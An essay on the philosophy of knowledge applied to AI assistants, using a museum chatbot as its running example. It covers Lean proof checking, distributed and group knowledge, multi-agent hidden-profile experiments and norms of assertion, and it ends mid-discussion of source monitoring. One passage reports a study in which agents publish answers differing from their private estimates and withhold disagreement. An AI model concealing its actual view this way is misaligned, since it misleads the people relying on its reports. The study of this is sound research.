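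In a human project, people had already come to know that a theorem was true without fully understanding its proof. Slides from Lean (2026) recount how the mathematician Peter Scholze had small lingering doubts about one of his own proofs. A team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean without fully understanding it, and it needed only minor corrections. It would be odd to deny that the team then knew the theorem was true, even though Scholze understood it better.

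In Scholze's case, a person had worked out the proof. When a model finds the proof, there may be no such person, which matters on some theories of testimony. Elizabeth Fricker allows that a traveller can learn a departure time from an automated airport announcement, because the announcement relays what is known. When Lean accepts a proof that nobody has read, there may be no human knowledge to relay. But people can learn things from instruments that nobody knew before, as Sam did when he read his daughter's temperature on the thermometer.

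A mathematician can therefore know that a theorem is true without anyone having followed its proof if she has confirmed that the formal statement means the same as the theorem, has good grounds to trust the checker, and has read its result correctly. If nobody has compared the formal statement with the theorem in the paper, Lean's acceptance doesn't yet give anyone knowledge of that theorem, even if it is true. Someone who has read only the formal statement can still know the formal result.

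The model has the best claim to credit because it found the proof. While the proof and Lean's result are in its context, it may have all the grounds the mathematician has, and it may also follow the argument. But if the same model wrote both the paper and the formal statement, it could have misread the original problem in the same way both times. Lean would still accept the proof, so someone else needs to read the statement.

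## Knowledge spread over several components

A mathematician who has checked a formal statement and read Lean's output can hold all the grounds for a theorem herself. In some tasks, no one person holds all the grounds for the result. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied one such task aboard a US Navy ship, where the crew must repeatedly work out the ship's position as it comes into port. Giere, in *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*, describes how sailors on each side of the ship take the bearings of landmarks and telephone them to the pilothouse. The navigator draws the bearings as lines on a chart, and the ship is where the lines cross. No one person could do all of this in the time available. Only the navigator and perhaps an assistant know the result until the navigator announces it.

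Hutchins calls this *distributed cognition*, meaning that people and instruments carry out a cognitive task together. Giere distinguishes it from pooling what several people already know. The sailors don't know the bearings beforehand, because the ship's routines produce each one when the navigator needs it. Rank also matters, because the navigator must be able to give the sailors orders.

Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* applies the idea to memory. An airliner slowing to land has to extend panels on its wings, and each wing setting has a minimum safe speed that depends on the plane's weight. In the example, the crew of an MD-80 jet read a weight of 121,600 pounds from a gauge and open a booklet at the card for 122,000 pounds. The card gives 227 knots with no panels extended, a lower speed for each further setting, and 128 knots for landing. About half an hour before landing,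 while they still have time, the pilots slide small pointers called speed bugs to these numbers on the rims of their airspeed dials. After that, they only have to see how close the needle is to a bug.

Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to call the bugs memory aids, as people usually do, because they don't improve the pilots' memories. The bugs replace a memory task with an easier visual one, and the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds. It does so more safely than a pilot could alone, since a bug stays put when someone interrupts the crew, and each pilot can check the other's dial against the card.

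### Distributed cognition without a distributed knower

Giere (2003) accepts nearly all of this but denies that ships, cockpits or telescopes know anything. *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition* uses the Hubble Space Telescope to argue that cognition can be spread over people and instruments while only the people are agents. In another example, a person uses a desktop computer to multiply two ten-digit numbers. The pair gets the answer faster than the person could alone, but it would be strange to say that the pair regrets forgetting it.

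The sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina had gone further. She studied physics experiments at CERN that involved hundreds of people over several years, and concluded that the experiment had replaced the individual as the knower. Giere suggests that we can avoid this conclusion by speaking impersonally. We can say "It has been scientifically established that p" without mentioning a knower, and individuals can still come to know the result in the ordinary way.

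Vaesen, in *Giere’s (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, replies that this concedes the view Giere wanted to replace. He divides the Hubble system's work into capturing data, sending it to Earth, putting it into a readable format and turning it into knowledge. If only a scientist can do the last step, the scientist produces the knowledge and the telescope just supplies evidence, which is the traditional picture. In *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound*, Giere answers that Vaesen has misread the principle of parity between people and artifacts, which Giere rejects anyway.

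Giere's position seems coherent to the extent that the navigator alone may know where the ship is, even though nobody could explain why the navigator is right without mentioning the sailors. But in all his examples a person receives the result, and he wrote that every cognitive system then in existence included a human. When the museum's assistant answers a visitor at midnight, the first person to know the closing time may be the visitor. Because Giere reserves knowledge for people, he would have to say that nothing in the machinery knew it, whatever the machinery does.

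Giere's rule for where a system ends is more useful here. He says the coal mines that power a particle accelerator in Indiana aren't part of its cognitive system, because electricity lets the machine run but makes no difference to which result it gives. A computer in Montana that processed the data would be part of the system. By this rule, the museum assistant's search index and date filter count as parts, but its power supply doesn't.

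### What follows from everything the members know

Logicians use "distributed knowledge" for something different, which needs no teamwork at all. It extends implicit knowledge from one agent to a group. A group has *distributed knowledge* of a claim if it is true in every possibility that no member can rule out. Let R_i(w) be the set of possibilities that member i can't rule out when the actual situation is w. Then a group G with n members has distributed knowledge of φ, written D_G φ, exactly when

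φ is true in every possibility in R_1(w) ∩ R_2(w) ∩ … ∩ R_n(w).

Suppose that the museum closes at either 5 pm or 8 pm on Thursdays. One component of the assistant has read the policy file, so it knows that late opening applies only during summer hours. Another has read the calendar, so it knows that summer hours have ended. There are four possibilities:

| Possibility | Given the policy | Given the calendar | Given both |
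|---|---|---|---|
| Summer hours, closes at 8 pm | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Summer hours, closes at 5 pm | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Summer hours over, closes at 8 pm | Impossible | Possible | Impossible |
| Summer hours over, closes at 5 pm | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The policy doesn't rule out the second row, because the file doesn't say that the museum stays open late on every summer Thursday. Each component's information still allows both closing times, so neither component knows which is right. Only one possibility is consistent with the information in both components, and in it the museum closes at 5 pm, so they have distributed knowledge that it does.

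A group can have distributed knowledge even if its members never exchange a message. The definition doesn't require anyone to have put the two facts together, so the assistant could keep telling visitors 8 pm all autumn. Distributed knowledge is what a perfect reasoner could conclude from everything the members know. Unlike algorithmic knowledge, it doesn't require a procedure that returns the answer.

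The definition also implies that a group can't lose distributed knowledge by gaining a member, since a new member can only rule out more possibilities. It assumes that each member's information is knowledge, and therefore true. If we counted everything in a document store as known, an old page saying "closes at 8 pm" would remove the last remaining row of the table, leaving no possibilities. When there are no possibilities, every claim is trivially true in all of them, so the group would "know" that the museum closes at 5 pm, at 8 pm and at noon.

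### Communities that know what their members have forgotten

*Group knowledge* is a stronger idea, because it treats the group itself as the knower. In *When is There a Group that Knows?*, Bird draws on distributed cognition and Durkheim's sociology to ask when a collection of people becomes a knower. His main example is the scientific community, which he thinks can know things that none of its members know.

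Povich, in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, sets out Bird's account as a definition. A community knows a claim if the claim is true, the relevant members can get access to it, and the community meets three conditions:

1. It characteristically produces statements.
2. It has mechanisms whose function is to make those statements more likely to be true.
3. It uses the statements as a basis for action or for further inquiry.

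Bird compares two scientists. Dr Q, a recluse, makes a discovery and dies without publishing it, so she knew something that the community didn't. Dr N publishes her discovery in a reputable journal, but after her death everyone forgets it. Bird says the community still knows what Dr N found. Nobody alive remembers either discovery, so the difference between the two cases must come from the journal.

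Lackey, who used the case of Morris and the passer-by against the strong ability condition, has three objections to this, and Povich answers each. Her first is that if a group knows something, it should be reasonable for the group to act on it, but a group acts only through its members. If the community approved a drug that was safe only because Dr N was right, and nobody remembered her result, the approval would be luck.

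Povich agrees that this approval would be irrational, but says that the community acted only *in accordance with* the result, not *on* it. He imagines a program that searches old papers for statistically sound results and passes them to a second program, which recommends a drug. An official clicks "approve" without having heard of Dr N. In this case, her paper helps to cause the decision through a process the community has reason to trust. This is a good answer for a community with such programs, which are much like a retrieval system, but a weaker one for the community in Bird's story, which had only the journal.

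Next, Lackey supposes that most scientists come to believe the opposite of Dr N's result and say so in lectures and papers. The community would then seem to believe this too, which should undermine its claim to know what she found. Povich replies that the conflict could just as well undermine the newer belief, because the community could easily have checked its own literature, much as a person can check a memory. He allows that if other publications misleadingly supported the newer belief, the two might cancel out.

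Lackey's last objection is that the community is only in a position to know. She compares it to someone who has on their desk an unopened letter in which a friend confesses to a crime. That person could learn about the crime by opening the letter, but doesn't know about it yet. Povich says the comparison assumes what it is meant to prove, because Bird would liken the paper to a memory that someone isn't currently recalling.

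The choice between letter and memory is the problem of cognitive bloat again, this time for a whole profession. One test is whether the information affects what the community does when nobody looks for it. By that test, Dr N's forgotten paper is more like the letter, but it becomes more like a memory once Povich's programs are running.

Bird's conditions are also stricter than they may look when we apply them to the museum's assistant. A page that no search could find is like Dr Q's unpublished results, while one that a search would find but nobody has asked about is like Dr N's paper. But if the store accepts any document anyone uploads, it has no mechanism for ensuring that its contents are true, so it fails Bird's second condition however easy the pages are to find.

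### Help from colleagues, or a group that knows

Pritchard is more cautious about groups. In *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge* (2022), he considers a scientist who relies on a colleague for calibration readings. Ordinarily this is just testimony, and she gains *socially facilitated* knowledge. If the two have worked together for years, with constant feedback and deep trust, the colleague's work may become part of her cognitive process. Her knowledge is then *socially extended*, but she is still the one who has it. The team itself knows something only in a third kind of case, perhaps without any member knowing it. Pritchard calls this group knowledge "distributed knowledge", which is different from the logicians' notion of the same name.

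He argues that anyone who claims a case of the third kind has to show that the first two wouldn't explain it equally well. He also borrows K. Brad Wray's observation that when a scientist turns out to have faked data, colleagues blame that scientist and not the team. *Commentary on 'Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge'* (Sprevak, 2022) concludes that the credit for a discovery probably belongs to individuals as well. Sometimes the fault is in the structure, as when an institution gives certain members more credibility than they deserve. But *Pritchard's reply to commentaries on 'Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge'* says that a system can fail this way without being a group knower.

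The point about blame seems weak for software. Engineers can often trace a wrong closing time to the calendar component, but that doesn't mean that component would have known the closing time if it had been working. Pritchard's demand for an argument is harder to answer. When a planning model reads a helper's summary and answers from it, we can describe the planner as learning from testimony, and positing a group knower explains nothing more. Someone who believes in group knowledge needs a case where the group's view differs from its members' views.

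### Three judges who cannot agree with themselves

Christian List and Philip Pettit studied a paradox that can arise when a group votes on several connected claims. Suppose that three models vote on whether a retrieved page is current, whether it is from the right museum, and whether it supports the answer "8 pm". All three follow the rule that the page supports the answer if and only if it is current and from the right museum.

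| | Page is current | Right museum | Supports "8 pm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can always give complete and consistent verdicts if it allows every consistent set of votes, counts all voters equally and treats every claim in the same way.

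A designer can give up the last requirement by having the judges vote only on the premises and letting software derive the conclusion. The system then accepts "8 pm", although two of its three judges reject it. If the judges instead vote only on the conclusion, the system rejects "8 pm", but no reason for rejecting it has majority support.

The two methods also differ in accuracy. If each judge is right about each premise 80% of the time, independently, a majority of three is right about a premise with probability

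0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

When both premises are true, voting on the premises gives the right conclusion about 80% of the time (0.896²). A single judge accepts both premises only 64% of the time, so voting on the conclusion gives the right result about 70% of the time. When exactly one premise is false, voting on the premises wrongly accepts the conclusion in about 9% of cases, compared with 7% for voting on the conclusion. Three copies of one model would probably share many of their errors, so both methods could do much worse than these figures.

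The system that votes on premises has a view that most of its members reject, so we can't reduce that view to the majority opinion. This partly meets Pritchard's demand, and List and Pettit think that groups organised in such ways can be agents in their own right. But the paradox concerns whether views are consistent, and a consistent view can be false. It also doesn't help when the judges lack the facts they need, or when one judge has a decisive fact and never mentions it.

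### Experiments on split information

Since 1985, psychologists have used a group task called the *hidden profile* to study facts that group members leave unmentioned. The facts that everyone shares favour a wrong option. Each member also has private facts, and the group can identify the right option only by combining them. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks for language models.

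In one task, four village leaders have to choose where to evacuate. All of them know that West City and East Town are ready to receive people, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One leader knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a huge fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the village should take the driveway to North Hill. The leaders have distributed knowledge that this is the right choice from the start, but nobody tells them that they hold different facts.

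Li and colleagues tested 15 models, with ten sessions per task. After discussion, agents with split information chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. GPT-4.1 had written most of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those that its agents could usually solve with all the facts and rarely without them. This selection guaranteed a large gap before discussion but didn't determine how much discussion would close it.

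We can measure that by comparing accuracy before discussion, after discussion and with full information:

share of the gap closed = (after − before) / (full − before)

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, going from 21.7% to 67.1%, compared with 98.1% with full information, so discussion closed about 59% of the gap. GPT-5 Nano gained nothing. Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to groups of four people, who also fell short, going from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people with full information. The groups closed about 54% of the gap, while GPT-4.1 closed 31% on the same tasks.

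The models failed mainly at sharing facts, not at reasoning from them. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 agents scored 3.7% after ordinary discussion and 92.6% when the experimenters made every agent reveal all its information in its first message. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 17.3% to 98.2%. Only instructing the agents to share all their information worked less well. In a separate test on three tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 46.7% with that instruction, compared with 73.3% when it had full information.

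Larger groups did worse, although in logic adding a member can never reduce a group's distributed knowledge. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. The decline wasn't steady, and the experimenters had only five tasks for each of the larger sizes. *Consilience* (2026) also warns that adding agents or rounds of discussion doesn't guarantee better reasoning.

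Telling one of four agents to argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2%, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. A short fixed procedure was more dependable. For two rounds, each agent stated one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted. With this procedure, GPT-4.1 scored 80.0% on the 18 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 72.7%, and the smaller Flash-Lite rose from 4.3% to 74.3%.

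All these models date from 2025, and current ones reason far better. This may not solve the problem, since better individual reasoning didn't reliably bring better pooling among the 15 models. But the fixed procedure worked without any change to the models, so a well-designed pipeline may work without better ones.

*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) uses a set-up closer to a retrieval system. All the agents see the same search results, and each also has documents that only it found. In each round, every agent writes a private best estimate, publishes an answer that may differ from it, and chooses whether to share one of its documents. The experimenters can compare the two answers to detect hidden disagreement. The paper finds that discussion helps less when agents keep their disagreement to themselves. Counting only published answers would miss that disagreement,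 and could make a group look more ignorant or more united than its members are.

### Telling pooled knowledge from scattered pieces

A system has pooled its knowledge only if some part of it reaches the conclusion because of all the necessary facts, and the conclusion is available to guide what the system does. The museum's assistant could do this in at least two ways. The software could put the policy and the calendar into one context, where a model works out that the museum closes at 5 pm. Or an ordinary program could look up the season, apply the policy and save "5 pm" for every component to read. The second method, which is much like setting a speed bug, uses no model.

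Other designs hold the separate facts without combining them. If one agent reads the policy, another reads the calendar and the two vote on a closing time, the vote combines their guesses rather than their facts. A planning model with helpers has a similar problem if a helper reports "open until 8 pm on Thursdays" and leaves out "in summer". Even a shared context may not be enough, since Mishra and Mishra found that agents with complete transcripts still failed to use all the facts they needed.

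A correct answer doesn't settle which kind of system we have. The museum model's weights already favour 5 pm, so it could give the right answer this autumn without reading either source. A tester has to vary both facts:

| Policy for Thursdays | Season | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open until 8 pm in summer hours only | Summer hours over | 5 pm |
| Open until 8 pm in summer hours only | Summer hours | 8 pm |
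| Open until 8 pm all year | Summer hours over | 8 pm |
| Open until 8 pm all year | Summer hours | 8 pm |

A system that answers from its weights gets only the first case right. One that always says 8 pm gets three of the four right, and so does one that looks only at the calendar. An average score of 75% is therefore no evidence of pooling, so the tester should look for systems that get all four cases right over repeated runs.

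The tester should also give both facts to a single model, to make sure it can solve the problem, and ask each component alone, to make sure the facts are split. If the single model succeeds and the pipeline fails, the pipeline has the facts but hasn't combined them. If the pipeline succeeds, the tester can block the messages between its components and run the cases again. If it still gets all four right, it must be getting the facts some other way.

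Querying each component again after a successful run shows which of them now contain the conclusion. It may be only in the context of the model that wrote the answer, just as only the navigator knows the ship's position at first. Unless the software saves the conclusion, the system will have to combine the two facts again for the next visitor.

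## What a system should know before it asserts what it has retrieved

Once part of the museum's assistant has concluded that the museum closes at 8 pm, the assistant still has to choose its words. "It closes at 8" is an *assertion*, a flat claim about how things are, while "According to the museum's site, it closes at 8" is more guarded. Philosophers disagree about how good a speaker's grounds must be before a flat claim is proper. The best-known answer is the *knowledge norm*, the rule that you should assert something only if you know it. Timothy Williamson defended it in 1996 and more fully in 2000. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, Williamson thinks this rule helps define assertion, much as the rules of chess define chess. Someone who asserts without knowing is like someone who gives an order without the authority to do so.

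### Why knowledge might be required

Williamson's case rests largely on how people talk. G. E. Moore noticed that it sounds absurd to say "The museum closes at 8 pm, but I don't know that it does". The two halves don't contradict each other, since a museum can close at 8 pm without the speaker knowing it. But if people who assert something present themselves as knowing it, the speaker denies in the second half what they conveyed in the first.

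People also respond to assertions by asking "How do you know?" Saying "I never claimed to know" isn't an adequate reply, and speakers who have no answer usually weaken their claim to "I think so" or "probably". Similarly, when asked whether the museum closes at 8, someone who can't say replies "I don't know", even though the question was about the museum and not about anyone's knowledge.

Lotteries provide a third argument. A ticket in a fair lottery with 10,000 tickets and one prize has a 99.99% chance of losing. Yet many people think it improper to say flatly, before the draw, that the ticket will lose. Williamson argues that this is improper because nobody knows the ticket will lose.

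The lottery argument matters for systems that choose how to answer based on how likely they are to be right. Suppose that 99 of the 100 museums in a region open on Thursdays, and an assistant tells a visitor that a particular one is open that day without looking it up. The assistant has a 99% chance of being right, but it is relying only on the odds, like someone who says a lottery ticket will lose. The museum's own page may be wrong more than 1% of the time, yet it seems a better basis for an unqualified answer, because it would probably list different hours if the museum were closed on Thursdays. If the knowledge norm is right, then, a high probability is not enough for an unqualified answer.

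### The teacher who doesn't believe her lesson

Many philosophers think the norm is too strict. Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, argues that it only has to be reasonable for the speaker to believe the claim, and that the speaker must assert it at least partly for that reason. Her best-known example is a creationist teacher who teaches evolution and appreciates how strong the evidence for it is, but whose faith keeps her from believing it. Because she doesn't believe it, she doesn't know it, yet she seems to be teaching what she should. Lackey calls this a *selfless assertion*.

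One reply is that the teacher is only presenting the curriculum, not speaking for herself. This seems right if she is reading from the textbook, but less so if a pupil asks whether it's really true and she says yes. Another reply is that she has accepted the claim and committed herself to it, which may be enough for knowledge even if she doesn't feel convinced.

An assistant could be in the teacher's position. Suppose its instructions say that the museum's page overrides everything else, but its reasoning shows that it still considers 5 pm more likely. If it follows the page and answers 8 pm, it has good evidence for the answer but doesn't believe it, to the extent that it believes anything. Lackey's norm allows this answer, but a norm of asserting only what one believes would forbid it.

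Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested which of these norms best fits language models' judgments about what speakers will say. They gave 12 models descriptions of a speaker called Robin and asked how likely she was to say various things. In one situation, Robin has engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but believes it isn't. Nearly all the models answered that she might say it isn't safe. Across 12 such situations, the answers from the Qwen, Gemma and Claude Haiku models fitted "assert only what you believe" better than "assert only what you can justify". The K2 models' answers fitted both about equally well when the models reasoned before answering.

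A model that followed the belief rule in its own assertions might tell the museum's visitor 5 pm despite what the page says. But the models were judging a fictional speaker, and they did so inconsistently. When they reasoned first and then had to explain why Robin had said "It's safe, but I don't believe it is", they accepted as explanations 27% to 58% of the situations in which they had said she wouldn't say it, depending on the model family. The Qwen and Haiku models also named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning, so they may have been recalling a textbook puzzle. The models' judgements are therefore weak evidence about how an assistant chooses its own words.

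Williamson and Lackey also disagree about reasonable mistakes. If the museum's director decides to close early and nobody edits the page, the assistant still says 8 pm. By Lackey's standard this answer is proper, whereas Williamson would say it breaks the rule but has a good excuse. Critics complain that Williamson's view creates two kinds of propriety when one is enough. But the distinction is useful to anyone running an assistant, because a false answer needs correcting even when nobody is to blame for it.

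Sanford Goldberg suggests that the standard for assertion varies with the conversation, depending partly on what everyone involved can reasonably take for granted about the listener's needs and the quality of the available information. That seems sensible for an assistant that answers questions about both gift shops and medical safety. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that defenders of flexible norms still have to explain why people so readily challenge assertions by asking how the speaker knows.

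### A diagnosis from a colleague

Lackey also argues that knowing something isn't always enough to warrant asserting it. *Expert Assertion and Knowledge* (Bird and Hills, 2024) quotes her main example in full. Matilda is an experienced oncologist. Scans of her patient Derek arrive on her day off, and Nancy, a competent student, reviews them. Before Derek's appointment, Nancy has time to tell Matilda only that he has pancreatic cancer. Matilda tells Derek, "I am very sorry to tell you this, but you have pancreatic cancer."

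Lackey accepts that Matilda knows the diagnosis. But her knowledge is *second-hand*, because it comes entirely from Nancy, and *isolated*, because she knows almost nothing else that bears on the diagnosis. Lackey thinks Matilda shouldn't state the diagnosis flatly, because as Derek's oncologist she should be able to explain it at least in part. Carter and Gordon, in *Norms of Assertion* (2011), agree about such cases and argue that the speaker lacks a kind of understanding.

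Bird and Hills don't share the intuition. They describe Sarah, a blood specialist whose laboratory sends her the underlying data only in difficult cases. In routine cases it sends just the result, since she would waste time reaching the same conclusion herself. When Sarah tells a patient that he is anaemic, she has only the laboratory's word, but she has done nothing wrong. Bird and Hills argue that medicine and science couldn't work if experts had to avoid such statements.

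They also compare two witnesses at congressional hearings. In Lackey's version, a committee asks Smith, a NASA manager, what destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. He has neglected his job and can only repeat a colleague's remark that an O-ring seal failed. In Bird and Hills's version, Jones testifies about a nuclear plant design and mentions the same failure as an example. She also heard about it only from colleagues, but her statement seems fine. They attribute the difference to what each committee asked for. Smith's committee wanted his expertise on that very question.

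This explanation also applies well to assistants. A model that has read one page about a museum's opening hours has isolated second-hand knowledge, but so does a person at an information desk who has just read the same page. The visitor wants to know the hours and doesn't expect an explanation. If the page belongs to the museum, is up to date and doesn't conflict with anything else the model has seen, an unqualified answer seems proper.

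Now suppose a visitor with a pacemaker asks whether an exhibit containing strong magnets is safe for him. The assistant finds one line: "Safe for visitors with pacemakers." The visitor may also need to know how close he can stand and which devices the museum considered. Replying "Yes, it's safe" would suggest that the assistant can answer those questions too. It should either tell him where the line comes from and refer him to someone who can answer them, or look for the details before replying. Matilda had no time to review the scans, but an assistant can often open several more pages in a few seconds.

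A language model's explanations can also make it hard to tell how little it has read. If Derek asked Matilda why she thought he had cancer, she would have to admit that she hadn't seen the scans or invent something. A model can easily write a plausible explanation from general knowledge in its weights. For example, it might write that the magnets are behind shielding when the page doesn't mention shielding. A good answer to "How do you know?" is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge when it comes from a model than when it comes from Matilda.

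A model that stands firm when a user disagrees is not reassuring either. *AssertBench* (2025) tested whether models kept their verdicts on factual statements when users presented the statements in a slanted way. Most models, including GPT-4.1, held more firmly to their verdicts on facts they had misjudged under neutral wording than on facts they had judged correctly. All the models it names are old by now, but the result is a reason not to treat firmness as a sign of knowledge.

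### Whether an assistant asserts anything

The knowledge norm applies directly to an assistant only if the assistant makes assertions. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that a speaker can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the people it deals with can sanction it. A model trained only to continue text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may fix that, but they argue that people still can't sanction the model.

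Butlin and Viebahn's best argument is about a thermometer with a feedback button, an example Williams and Bayne (2024) discuss in *Chatting with Bots*. People press the button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. So people keep track of its accuracy, and it responds to their complaints. But losing credibility isn't bad for a thermometer, so pressing the button doesn't sanction it. Butlin and Viebahn think the same is true of current chatbots, because there is little reason to think they are conscious or care about anything.

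Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer also lacks many other abilities that speakers have. It can't defend a reading, explain it or switch from stating facts to telling a story. Chatbots do all of these things, and they often withdraw a claim when someone shows that it is wrong. Losing credibility isn't clearly bad for toddlers either, but a toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks what she did today is doing something close to asserting that she went to the zoo. Williams and Bayne call this *proto-assertion* and think that chatbots do it too, though not in the same way.

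They support this by arguing that the abilities behind assertion develop gradually. A child can partly understand a word, and a model can have internal states that resemble beliefs in some ways and not others. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel object that nobody can assert something to a degree, any more than they can place a bet to a degree. That may be true of a single act, but the abilities needed for it could still develop gradually. A more practical problem is that the idea of proto-assertion doesn't settle how much a speaker needs to know. Parents forgive a toddler who gets the day of the zoo trip wrong, but the museum's visitor needs the right closing time.

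According to the *proxy* view, the assistant speaks for someone else. Philip Nickel compares artificial speech to that of an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but her father is responsible for what she says. If the museum's assistant is like her, the museum itself asserts that it closes at 8 pm. The view is most convincing where an organisation has endorsed a system's output in advance, as in Green and Michel's example of a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines.

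Butlin and Viebahn raise a dilemma about speaking for someone else. A messenger who only reads from a script doesn't assert anything herself, but a spokesperson who chooses her own words does, because she makes claims about what her employer thinks. The spokesperson therefore has to meet the usual requirements for assertion. An assistant that composes its own sentences seems more like the spokesperson.

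In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that a company can't answer for everything its chatbot tells people. If a chatbot wrongly says "The movie starts at 8 pm", blaming the company seems misplaced because it didn't control or foresee that sentence. This argument depends heavily on Löhr's example, an imagined assistant that keeps learning from its owner after the sale. The museum's assistant has fixed weights and reads a page the museum writes, so the museum can reasonably stand behind what the assistant says about closing times. If the assistant also recommends a café across the street, it is harder to say that the museum has vouched for the café's hours. The proxy view may therefore be right about only some of an assistant's statements.

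Sparrow and Flenady (2025) conclude in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only where people accept responsibility for them. That seems too strong if Sosa is right that people can learn from any reliable instrument. Still, if nobody takes responsibility for an answer, the visitor has nobody to ask for reasons or a correction.

The museum's assistant should word its answer in much the same way whichever of these views is right. A visitor who reads "It closes at 8" will plan the evening around it, whether the sentence is an assertion, a proto-assertion or the museum's own statement made through a machine. The museum would expect a member of staff to have good grounds for telling a visitor this, and it has the same reason to expect good grounds from the assistant.

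### Four ways to give the closing time

The table compares four wordings. "The model" here means the model with its present context.

| Wording | What it commits the speaker to | What the speaker needs to know | Who could know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It closes at 8" | The closing time | That the museum closes at 8 | The museum; the model or the deployed system, if the page is right and not by luck |
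| "According to the museum's site, it closes at 8" | What the site says | That the site is the museum's and gives 8 | The model, if the software gives it the live page and its address |
| "According to the museum's site, updated on 3 November, it closes at 8" | What the site says and when someone updated it | The above, and what the date refers to | The model, if the software also supplies the date and its meaning |
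| "The site says 8, though I had 5" | What the site says and what the speaker would otherwise have answered | What the site says, and that the weights favour 5 | The deployed system, if it also runs the model without the page; perhaps the model |

The bare model hasn't seen the page, so it couldn't know enough to use any of these wordings. If the director has decided to close early, the flat answer is false, but the second and third wordings are still true.

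Attribution isn't automatically safe, though. "According to the museum's site" is a claim about the site as it is now. If the software copied the page in March, the assistant knows only what the site said in March. (How often models attribute claims accurately is a separate, empirical question.)

Adding the date lets the visitor do some of the checking. Someone who knows that summer hours ended last week will be suspicious of a page from August. But the date may be when the software fetched the page, not when anyone edited it. Even an edit date may only reflect a change to the café menu, so it doesn't show that anyone checked the hours that day.

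The fourth wording is the hardest to justify. The weights favour 5 pm, but the model writing the answer can't simply look up what it would have said without the page. If it wrote a draft before searching, the draft may still be in its context. Otherwise the software could run the model again without the page and pass on the result. Even an accurate report might not help, because the weights are probably just out of date. In that case, mentioning 5 pm makes the visitor doubt a good source. 5 pm would be worth mentioning if it came from another current source, such as a notice on the museum's door.

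Attributed claims also avoid Moore's paradox. "According to the site, it closes at 8, but I don't know whether it does" makes sense because the speaker hasn't claimed that the museum closes at 8. Zheng and colleagues found that models recognise a related difference. They asked whether it made sense for Robin to say "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The models accepted this more often when she was reading the first half from a worksheet and adding her own comment than when she was asserting it. The difference averaged 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. The same change of setting raised acceptance of an ordinary sentence by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. They didn't test attribution itself, but a speaker who attributes a claim similarly avoids vouching for it.

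If the assistant has just read the museum's own live page, it should probably answer a routine question by stating the answer and linking to the page, which is short and lets the visitor check it. It is better to name the source in the sentence when the page is old, when someone other than the museum wrote it, or when the visitor may need more than it contains.

### Passing on falsehoods politely

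If a speaker can attribute a claim without vouching for it, a system could repeat any falsehood as long as it named a source. Suppose an assistant reads on a listings site that a museum is free, and on the museum's own page that entry is €12. If it tells a visitor, "According to the listings site, entry is free," the statement is true, but the visitor will probably arrive without expecting to pay.

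The assistant is still at fault, because the visitor asked what entry costs. By answering with the listings site's claim, the assistant implies that the site is reliable, and it has good reason to think otherwise. A speaker who attributes a claim is responsible for choosing the source, reporting it accurately and mentioning any serious doubts about it. The assistant reported the source accurately but chose it poorly and didn't mention the reasons to doubt it.

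If the museum's page is wrong and no reasonable check would have revealed the error, the assistant deserves little or no blame for repeating it. If the assistant cites the page, the visitor can see where the mistake came from and tell the museum, which can correct the page.

The objection is right that designers can be tempted to put "according to" in front of every answer, because doing so takes less work than checking sources and makes the system harder to catch in a false statement. But visitors would soon stop noticing the phrase, as they ignore a standing notice that answers may contain errors. They can learn something from it only if the assistant leaves it out and states the answer directly when its grounds are good enough.

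## Whether models can tell where their claims came from

An assistant that answers "5 pm" and links to the museum's page may not have got the time from that page, though most visitors will assume it did. The link may show only that the page agrees with the answer. People have a similar problem with their own memories. A man may be sure that a neighbour told him about a burglary when he actually dreamed it. Psychologists call the ability to work out where a memory came from *source monitoring*.

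In an influential account of how people tell where their memories came from, Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed that people judge a memory's source from its qualities. Memories of things people perceived tend to contain more sensory detail, while memories of things they imagined tend to contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, note that people make systematic mistakes, often taking something they imagined for something they perceived.

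A model that answers with a document in its context has two possible sources, the document and its weights. Suppose that the museum has always closed at 5 pm on Fridays, so the weights and the current page agree. We can ask three things about the assistant's answer and its link:

- **Support.** Does the page say what the assistant says?
- **Cause.** Did the page lead the model to say it?
- **Report.** If someone asks the model which source it used, is its reply correct?

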